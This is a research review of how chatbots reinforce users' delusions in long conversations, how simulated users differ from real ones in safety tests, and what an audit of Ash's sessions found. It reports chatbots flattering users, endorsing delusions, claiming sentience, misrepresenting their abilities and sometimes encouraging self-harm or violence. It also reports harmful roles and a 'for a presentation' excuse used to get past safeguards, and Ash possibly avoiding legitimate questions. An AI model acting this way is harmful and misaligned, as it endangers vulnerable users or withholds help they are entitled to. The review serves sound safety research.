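Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, obtained the full transcript and published an analysis of it (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*). He ran classifiers that OpenAI had developed for its research with MIT and released publicly. According to Futurism, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

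These rates are the share of replies that showed each of two traits, and neither trait is always a fault, since an assistant should agree with a user who is right. To judge how abnormal the rates are, we would need the same classifiers' results for ordinary conversations of similar length. A single figure for the whole transcript also can't show whether ChatGPT agreed this much on the first evening. If it did, a short test for sycophancy could have found the problem, and the length of the conversation mainly gave it time to do damage. If agreement rose over the three weeks, only a long test would have found the problem.

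A typical single-turn safety test would probably have missed the problem, because ChatGPT failed throughout the middle of the conversation and could have passed tests built from the beginning and end. An opening message about a thought experiment contains nothing dangerous. "Are you just hyping me up?" can't be understood without the conversation before it. An assistant that reads the finished theory in one message may well reject it, as Gemini eventually did.

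### The chat logs of 19 users

Brooks later helped a research team find other people with similar experiences. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users. Many of the users came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and journalists referred others. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

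The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "the chatbot claims to be sentient". A language model then scored how well each code fitted every message, from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. A code counted as present if it scored at least 7, or at least 9 for the codes about harm and a few others.

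To check the results, three people rated 20 messages for each code, half of them chosen because the language model had applied that code. For five codes, the table shows the average rate across the 19 users and how many of the language model's positive labels a majority of the raters confirmed.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Labels confirmed in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
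| Gave the user or the chat grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresented its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The sentience figure looks fairly reliable, but the share of messages with grand significance could be much lower than 37.5%. In the half of the check that used random messages, the language model applied a code 49 times and the human majority only 25 times, so the model probably overcounts in general. The paper also gives two figures for the share of messages with some form of sycophancy, more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another.

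The researchers read every message that the language model had marked as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 and 82 of them. Within the next three messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. In the violent cases, it discouraged violence in 16.7% and encouraged it in 33.3%. (One passage gives 17% for encouragement, which may be a slip for the discouragement figure.)

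People checked a sample of the labelled replies and confirmed only three of ten labelled as facilitating self-harm and three of ten labelled as facilitating violence, so the true rates of encouragement may be well below 9.9% and 33.3%. Even a low rate matters, since one of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

### Longer conversations and missing comparisons

Even these users mostly had short conversations. The median was 14 messages, or about seven turns, but the longest ran to 5,067 messages. One user sent or received 31% of all the messages.

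Moore and colleagues tested which message codes were associated with longer conversations by predicting how many messages remained after each one, controlling for its position in the conversation. After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. The researchers suggest that safeguards on these subjects may degrade over many turns.

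The regression provides little evidence of degradation. At the halfway point, a 20-message conversation has ten messages left and a 2,000-message one has 1,000, so comparing the messages left at the same relative point means comparing long conversations with short ones. The regression shows that romantic messages are more common in long conversations, but not that they become more common as a conversation goes on. It also doesn't account for differences between people, so a few users who always talk for hours, mostly about love, would be enough to link romance with length. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romantic talk could be either a cause or a result of heavy use.

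The selection of users also limits the findings. They volunteered or were approached because something had gone badly wrong, and the team left out logs with no sign of delusions. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person, but this doesn't show that doing so is dangerous, because the study includes nobody who did the same without coming to harm. Suppose a million people have long talks with a chatbot that claims to be sentient, and 100 of them develop delusions. A study of 19 of those 100 would find the claim in every log, even though only one user in 10,000 came to harm.

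The logs can therefore show how failures unfold but not how often they occur. OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania is closer to a measure of frequency, but it doesn't show how many of those users became ill or got worse because of ChatGPT.

### Who kept the delusion going

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs of the same 19 people to estimate how users and chatbots influenced each other. They labelled 28.6% of chatbot messages and 15.3% of user messages as endorsing a delusion.

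In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later messages more likely to endorse one too. This effect shrinks by a constant proportion with each further message from the party it acts on. New effects add to what is left of the old ones, so a run of delusional messages can build up a strong influence. The table gives the strength of each effect, the number of messages it takes to halve, and the average accumulated influence. Strength and influence are in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

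| Influence | Strength of one push | Messages until half has faded | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message has a large immediate effect on the chatbot, but the effect is nearly gone within two or three replies. The chatbot's own delusional replies have weaker effects that last longer, and these effects accumulate because the chatbot produces so many such replies. Without any influence from earlier messages, a typical reply in this model has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion. The average influence of the chatbot's earlier replies raises that chance to about 19%. In roughly a quarter of replies, their influence raises it to 36% or more.

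The chatbot's average effect on the user is smaller, raising the chance that a user's message endorses a delusion from about 5% to 7%. A version of the model without this effect fitted the logs significantly worse, so Mehta and colleagues conclude that the chatbot and the user influenced each other. With 390,000 messages, however, even a modest effect will be highly statistically significant.

The researchers stress that their results are correlations over time, and the chatbot's influence on itself is especially easy to overestimate. Suppose a man says his neighbours are signalling to him, then writes "go on" five times, and the chatbot gives a delusional reply each time. Because "go on" doesn't endorse anything, the statistical model would count those replies as the chatbot's influence on itself. But the man is still asking about his neighbours, and an assistant with no tendency to copy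 its earlier replies might answer in the same way.

The rate of fading also bears on whether safeguards wear down over weeks, because only about 6% of a delusional reply's effect remains after ten further replies. In this model of fading, a delusion lasts for thousands of messages because new delusional replies keep arriving, and ten sober replies in a row would remove most of the chatbot's influence on itself. But the DelusionEval benchmark, which uses similar logs, found that chatbots failed to discourage self-harm more often with 350 older messages in view. Either older text matters in ways that the model of fading leaves out, or the two kinds of failure behave differently.

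### Drift away from the assistant character

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a change inside the model during such conversations. Developers train a language model to play a helpful assistant, but it can still play other characters. The researchers had three models that anyone can download (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes text. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the ordinary assistant and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it shows how much its internal state resembles that of the ordinary assistant.

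The researchers then ran conversations of up to 15 turns between these models and simulated users, 100 in each of four areas. In coding and writing conversations, the models drifted slightly but stayed in the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness, they moved much further away. This happened with all three models and with each of the three language models that played the user.

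The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position on its next reply, so the number of turns does not seem to be the main cause of the drift. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept the model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands to describe its inner experience moved it away. In one conversation, Qwen was playing a broker of illegal information until a series of practical questions brought it back, and it then refused the next harmful request about half the time. Much of the drift in the therapy conversations may therefore come from what users say as they open up, although their later messages also depend on the model's earlier replies.

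This could explain why the role-playing models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested became more cautious over a hundred turns. Ordinary requests for recipes and travel plans would bring a model back towards its assistant persona, while weeks of talk about cosmic secrets would move it further away.

To see whether drift leads to harm, Lu and colleagues had the models answer an unrelated question in each of the 275 roles, then asked one of 440 harmful questions. The further a model was from the assistant end on its first reply, the more often it gave a harmful second reply, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models near the assistant end rarely did. Distance wasn't the only factor, since the "angel" and "demon" roles were about equally far from the assistant but the demon was more harmful. The experiment is only indirect evidence about drift, because a role instruction moved the models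 rather than a long emotional conversation.

The researchers also tested a way to stop the drift, which they call activation capping. At several layers of the network, they replace the activation *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0),

where *v* is the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along it and *τ* is a threshold. If *v* has length 1, the threshold is 10 and the position is 4, the formula adds 6 units in the assistant's direction. If the position is 12, nothing changes.

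When jailbreaks assigned Qwen and Llama a harmful role, capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' combined scores on four tests of ability. These jailbreaks had succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time without capping, so a model that replied harmfully to 80 out of 100 would still do so for about 32 with capping.

The researchers also replayed a few long conversations with capping, keeping the user's messages the same. In one, a simulated user who believed that Qwen was becoming conscious mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen originally replied, "You're not losing touch with reality," but with capping it hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. Because the messages were identical, the difference shows that the model's internal state contributed to the bad replies. But the researchers chose these conversations as illustrations, and none of the three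 models is among the most capable or reasons before answering.

### A simulated audit of ChatGPT

*The Assistant Axis* measures a position inside the model at each turn. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) instead grades what ChatGPT wrote over more than 1,000 conversation turns. GPT-5 reinforced delusions and escalated less than GPT-4o, and it referred users to outside help more appropriately. But it remained sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

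The audit also found that behaviour changed in different ways during a conversation, that the ChatGPT website and the API gave different results, and that the "same" model behaved differently when tested at another time. API test results may therefore not match what a person using the website would experience. This matters for most of the experiments in earlier sections, which used models through an API or ran downloaded copies.

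The users' logs only partly support the finding about GPT-5. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5 still showed sycophancy and delusions in the conversations they collected, but they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o.

### Consistency, flattery, memory and the user's part

Dohnány and colleagues (2026) argue that a chatbot's tendencies and a person's biases reinforce each other in a feedback loop, and they show in simulations that such a loop can amplify beliefs. It is harder to work out how much the chatbot and the person each contribute.

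Mehta and colleagues consider the chatbot's consistency with its own replies a bigger factor than sycophancy, which they define as the influence between user and chatbot. The distinction depends partly on how they define the terms, because a chatbot that flattered everyone at a steady rate would produce long runs of delusional replies, which their model could count as consistency.

When the user changes their mind, a sycophantic assistant should change with them, while one that sticks to its earlier replies should resist. Brooks's ChatGPT gave in when he confronted it, which looks like sycophancy. But when one of the 19 users presented articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted the chatbot's claims about AI sentience, the chatbot dismissed them. That looks more like consistency, and so does Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of conversations in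 which an older model may have been sycophantic.

Memory features could carry a delusion from one conversation to the next. The American Psychiatric Association's *Psych News Special Report* lists persistent memory, mirroring and flattery among the things that can turn fragile ideas into fixed beliefs. The median conversation was 14 messages long, so many of the 19 users must have continued a delusion across separate chats. Some did this by hand. One user had the chatbot write a message to preserve its personality and pasted it into new conversations, so switching off the memory feature would not have been enough to prevent this. Moore and colleagues left out messages that ChatGPT hides from users, which can affect its replies, so any effect of saved memories would look like the chatbot's own behaviour in their data.

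The user's escalation has the strongest immediate effect in Mehta's model, and the user's latest message largely determines an AI model's position on the Assistant Axis. People incorporated radio and television into their delusions long before chatbots existed. Some of the chatbot users in these logs might have become ill anyway, and the logs aren't enough to rule this out for any one person.

Mehta and colleagues point out that it would be unethical to experiment on vulnerable people by giving them more or less agreeable chatbots, but testing the chatbot's behavior doesn't require putting anyone at risk. Researchers could replace the chatbot's delusional replies in these logs with sober ones and grade its next reply, much as Li and colleagues blanked out a model's earlier replies in ordinary tasks. They could then restore the original replies and tone down the user's messages instead. Neither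 test would show whether the user would have believed a sober answer.

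## Simulated users compared with real ones, and an audit of 20,000 conversations

Scores from tests with simulated users carry over to real use only if the simulated users behave enough like people. Studies from 2026 found large differences between the two, some of which would make a safety rate too high and others too low. Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health assistant Ash, avoided this problem by auditing 20,000 real conversations with its users, but the audit has its own limits.

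### Real and simulated users doing the same tasks

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took about 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in which someone spent at least four turns on a single task. They reduced each conversation to a short task description, such as writing a résumé for an accounts assistant, and had seven simulators pursue the same task with GPT-4o-mini. They compared the real and simulated users on eight features, including what they asked for, the feedback and personal details they gave, the emotions they showed and how much they wrote.

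Six of the simulators were general-purpose models told to act as either a generic person or one invented to suit the task. The seventh, UserLM, was trained on real WildChat messages. The last column below shows the average number of words a user wrote per turn.

| User | Turns per conversation | User's words per conversation | Words per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.0 | 150 | 21 |
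| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic person | 7.0 | 418 | 60 |
| Gemma 3, generic person | 4.3 | 309 | 72 |
| GPT-5.2, generic person | 5.0 | 659 | 131 |
| GPT-5.2, person suited to the task | 7.0 | 2,102 | 300 |

The general-purpose models also tended to praise the assistant more, express more joy and reveal more about their relationships, past and plans. UserLM's feedback was much closer to that of real people, with a distance of 6.7 on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 25 to 45 for the others. UserLM had an advantage because some of the real conversations in the comparison also came from WildChat.

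Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier to deal with than real ones, so tests that use them may be too optimistic. They infer this from the users' behaviour and did not measure how well the assistant did with each kind of user. Their data also provide little evidence about long emotional conversations, because they left out the part of WildChat labelled toxic, only 62 of the conversations were about mental health, and every simulation stopped by the tenth turn. Real users talked longer about some subjects than others, and the general-purpose models barely reproduced this pattern.

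### Whether an unrealistic user changes the result

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks with an assistant that was also tested with 31 simulators. The simulators gave all their details at the start and rarely objected when the assistant made a mistake. The assistant succeeded more often with them than with people.

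The size of the error depended on the simulator. Across tasks grouped by difficulty, the assistant's success rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its rate with people by about 10 points on average. Its rates with different groups of people differed from each other by about 8 points. With GPT-5.1 as the customer, the gap was 17 points, although GPT-5.1 wrote more like a person than GPT-4o did. A realism score for a simulator's style is therefore a poor guide to the error in a test.

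Disagreement about beliefs matters more in conversations about delusions than in customer service, where there is little of it. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, used WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed a belief the user held. Five models read each conversation up to that point and wrote the user's next message. The table shows how often that message disputed what the assistant had said.

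| Who wrote the next message | After the assistant challenged the user | After the assistant endorsed the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Four of the five pushed back more than real people, the reverse of the customer-service result. (The Claude models wrote messages for only 200 of the conversations, where the real rates were about 21% and 9%.)

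Luna reacted more to the facts than to the disagreement. When the assistant endorsed a view that a grader judged wrong, Luna disputed it 58% of the time, compared with 12% for real users. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, while Luna, playing that user, explained why it was wrong. If Luna had played Allan Brooks, its knowledge of mathematics might have led it to reject the formula within a few turns.

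Telling Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown reduced its pushback in such cases from 57% to 41%, still far above the rate for real users. But language models did all the labelling, and according to one of two alternative graders, a challenge raised pushback by almost the same amount in Luna as in real users.

### Simulated patients in K-Bench

A simulated patient also has to show signs of danger at a believable pace. In September 2026, *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to play 200 patients, 160 of whom were at risk from suicide, self-harm, domestic violence or substance misuse, often from several at once. Conversations ran for up to 20 "talk turns", a term that often counts each speaker's message separately, so the limit could be as low as ten exchanges.

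The team checked how realistic the simulated patients were by comparing them with real people in 50 voice conversations with Amanda, another mental health chatbot. They split the real and simulated patients' words into pieces of about 20 words, used a model to convert each piece into numbers that represent its meaning, and measured how close the two sets were. They found substantial overlap and concluded that the simulated patients were realistic.

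The check supports a narrower conclusion because it did not test the realism of the 160 simulated patients at risk, who matter most for safety. The original studies did not let people at risk continue, so the 50 real conversations contained no risk, and the team could compare them only with simulated patients who were not at risk. The check also ignores the order of the short pieces it compares, so it can't tell whether a simulated patient mentions suicide at turn 3 when a real one would have waited until turn 30. Finally, the team gives no distance between two halves of the real conversations, which would show how much overlap to expect from real people.

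Across 125 model configurations, K-Bench scores for clinical judgement, which covers recognising risk, were close to saturation, averaging 99.8 out of 100. Scores for exploring the risk, by asking about triggers, immediacy and sources of support, averaged 79.9 and ranged from 22 to 93. The difficulty came from requiring the model to ask the right questions, not from the longer conversation alone.

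Some conversations reached the limit before the model got to safety planning. The grader left out anything a conversation had not reached, so the scores don't show how models would have handled it. Vowels and colleagues call for longer and repeated conversations. Kivira Health, whose chief technology officer jointly led the study, paid for the engineering.

Other tests with simulated patients are about as short. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) capped its 90 conversations at 20 turns or 4,000 words to standardise the time clinicians spent rating them. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots. Extending the conversations that had ended early to ten turns barely changed the results, but this doesn't show what happens after a hundred turns. Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025)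 report in *MindEval* that models did worse in longer interactions. They checked their simulated patients against ten psychologists posing as patients. Using psychologists allowed them to include symptoms, but professionals playing patients may not write like people in distress.

### Which way the differences push a safety rate

None of these studies measured the error in a safety rate directly. The likely direction follows from how each difference would affect the assistant.

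| How simulated users differ from real ones | Likely effect on the measured safety rate |
|---|---|
| They reveal more about themselves | Too high, because warning signs are easier to notice |
| They praise the assistant more | Too high in tests of standing firm, but possibly too low where praise encourages flattery |
| They push back more often | Too low, if pressure makes the assistant give in |
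| They correct their own false beliefs | Too high in tests of delusions |
| They rarely leave | Too low per conversation, because the assistant has more chances to fail |
| Their conversations stop after 10 or 20 turns | Too high per conversation, and also per reply if replies get worse later |

These errors won't reliably cancel out, and no single correction would suit every simulator. Tests with OpenAI's adversarial simulated users probably underestimate how safe ordinary conversations are, while tests with a talkative, grateful simulated user may overestimate it.

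Comparing two assistants with the same simulator removes only part of the error. Luna disputed an assistant most often when the assistant agreed with something false. In a test of delusions, a simulator like that would most help the assistants that agree too readily, because it would keep prompting them to reconsider. The gap between good and bad assistants would then look smaller than it is.

### Saturated tests and a test that separates models

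In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) first ran Ash and six general-purpose models through published tests. The table shows unsafe replies to the SimpleSafetyTests prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, and harmful replies to 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The last column shows the results after the tester added "This is for a presentation."

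| Model | SimpleSafetyTests, unsafe | 30 prompts, harmful | 30 prompts with the excuse added, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.05% | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 20.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 52.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 42.7% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0% | 17.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 22.7% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 25.1% | 75.7% |

GPT-5.1 passed all 2,000 attempts on SimpleSafetyTests but gave harmful replies to more than half of a separate set of 30 prompts. Both tests consist of single messages, so conversation length can't explain the difference. GPT-4o graded both, but under different instructions. For SimpleSafetyTests it judged whether the reply was safe overall, while for the 30 prompts it counted any information that could enable harm as a failure. The 30 prompts may also have been harder to recognise as dangerous.

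The excuse tripled Kimi K2's rate and slightly lowered GPT-5.2's. It is unclear whether this was a multi-turn effect, because the paper describes the excuse as a second message in one place and as an addition to the first message in another.

The multi-turn test was saturated as well, with Ash and the OpenAI models giving safe replies at least 98.9% of the time. It uses one script of nine messages about self-harm and another of eleven about suicide, in which the user reframes the request as an academic question and keeps asking for more detail. The rate is per reply, and it can be high even when a larger share of conversations include a failure. GPT-5.2's 98.9% on the suicide script means 12 unsafe replies out of 1,100, in 100 runs of the script. Those 12 could fall in as few as two conversations or as many as 12, so between 2% and 12% of the conversations contained an unsafe reply.

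Ash's low rate of harmful replies may partly reflect a reluctance to answer. In another test, the models were asked about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Ash answered directly in 25 of 100 attempts, compared with 84 to 100 for the GPT-5 models. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's lower rate could be good calibration or indiscriminate avoidance.

### The audit of 20,000 sessions

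Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. The model itself should offer crisis resources, such as the US helpline 988. A separate classifier scans the user's messages and shows a banner with resources when it detects risk. The audit looked for sessions in which both failed.

Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 sessions from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share data for research. They ran a language model on each session four times to flag possible risk. Two psychologists reviewed each flagged session that the classifier had missed, and a third settled disagreements.

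| | September | December | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the language model | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Reviewed by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Ash gave crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| Ash gave none | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In September, one flag in four readings was enough to send a session for review. This produced more false alarms than the clinicians could handle, so the threshold rose to three flags in December.

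The 77 successes are good evidence that the model can catch what the classifier misses. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, in which black meant thinking about it intensely. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag it, but Ash interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources.

The paper's headline failure rate is 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged sessions. But clinicians found no risk in 264 of those sessions, so no failure was possible there. The paper's methods section defines the main measure as a share of sessions with confirmed risk, which gives 3 of 80, or 3.75%. That figure is too high for the whole system because it leaves out the people the classifier protected. If all 456 sessions that the classifier caught involved real risk, the rate would be 3 of 536, or 0.56%. Clinicians did not review those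 456, so the true rate among flagged sessions with real risk is between 0.56% and 3.75%.

### Six risky conversations out of 600

Reviewing only the flagged sessions would miss any risks the language model overlooked, so clinicians also read 600 sessions drawn at random from the 20,000, without knowing what the automated systems had found. Six contained real risk, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

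When researchers see no failures in *n* cases, they can put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the failure rate with 95% confidence. For 600 sessions this gives the 0.5% in the paper, but that limit covers all conversations, and only about 1% of them involve risk. An assistant that never offered help to anyone would therefore fail in only about 1% of conversations. The 0.5% limit rules out an assistant that fails every time there is risk, but not one that fails fairly often in those conversations.

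For someone in danger, what matters is how often Ash fails in risky conversations. The random sample included six of these, and Ash failed in none. If Ash failed in a share *q* of all risky conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in six would be (1 − *q*)^6. This falls to 5% when *q* is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 39%. The random sample alone is therefore consistent with Ash failing in more than a third of risky conversations.

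The flagged sessions suggest that the real rate is much lower. If 1% of the 20,000 sessions involved risk, the three known failures were 1.5% of about 200 risky sessions. Stamatis and colleagues estimate that there could have been about 5.5 failures, or nearly 3%, if the language model flagged only 54% of risky sessions, the lower end of the confidence interval for its detection rate. Their estimate assumes that the model was as likely to flag the risky sessions Ash mishandled as any others. It may have been less likely to, because one language model may miss the same subtle hints as another.

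The language model is also instructed to treat a flag as probably unjustified if the current session shows nothing worrying on its own, even if earlier sessions did. The audit would therefore probably miss a request that is worrying only because of an earlier session, which is the kind OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to catch.

### What counts as a success

A session counted as a success if Ash offered crisis resources at any point, even if it gave a dangerous answer elsewhere. The measure can also be too strict. In one of the three failures, Ash talked a user through an urge to self-harm without naming a helpline, and the user wrote afterwards that the urge had gone away.

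Stamatis and colleagues don't report results by session length, although a session needed only three messages to qualify. Length could matter for Ash in particular because the system monitors the model's replies more closely for up to five turns after the classifier confirms a risk. The audit doesn't show whether Ash's replies were as safe after that monitoring ended, including much later in a long session.

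Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI, and the company helped fund the research of a fifth. The researchers counted all three failures, including the debatable ones, and published their instructions to the language model. But outsiders can't repeat the audit because the transcripts are confidential.

### What an audit and a simulation can each detect

An audit can find dangers that nobody thought to simulate, such as the user's colour code, and can estimate how often they occur. But it needs very large samples. To show that an assistant fails fewer than 1% of people at risk, clinicians would need about 300 risky conversations with no failures. If 1% of conversations are risky, they would have to read about 30,000 drawn at random. Using a language model to pick out likely cases saves most of that reading, but the audit then misses any cases the model doesn't recognise.

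A simulation can supply risky conversations. K-Bench gives every model 160 of them, compared with six in the random sample from Ash. A simulation can also give the same patient to two assistants, or have the patient first mention suicide at turn 50. An audit can't do either, and it can't show what a different reply would have led to. Replaying real conversations with a new last reply, as OpenAI does, is somewhere between a simulation and an audit.

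OpenAI also audits real use of ChatGPT after release. GPT-5.4 gave 3.7 unsafe replies on self-harm per 100,000, and Ash had three failures, or 15 per 100,000 sessions. These rates can't show which assistant is safer, because OpenAI counted replies that broke its policies, while Slingshot counted whole sessions in which neither safeguard offered help.

Slingshot could use the sessions it already has to study how conversation length affects Ash's responses. Three failures are too few to show a trend, but every confirmed session contains a first sign of risk, and 77 also contain an offer of help. Counting the turns between the two would show whether Ash takes longer to offer help when the first sign comes late in a conversation.
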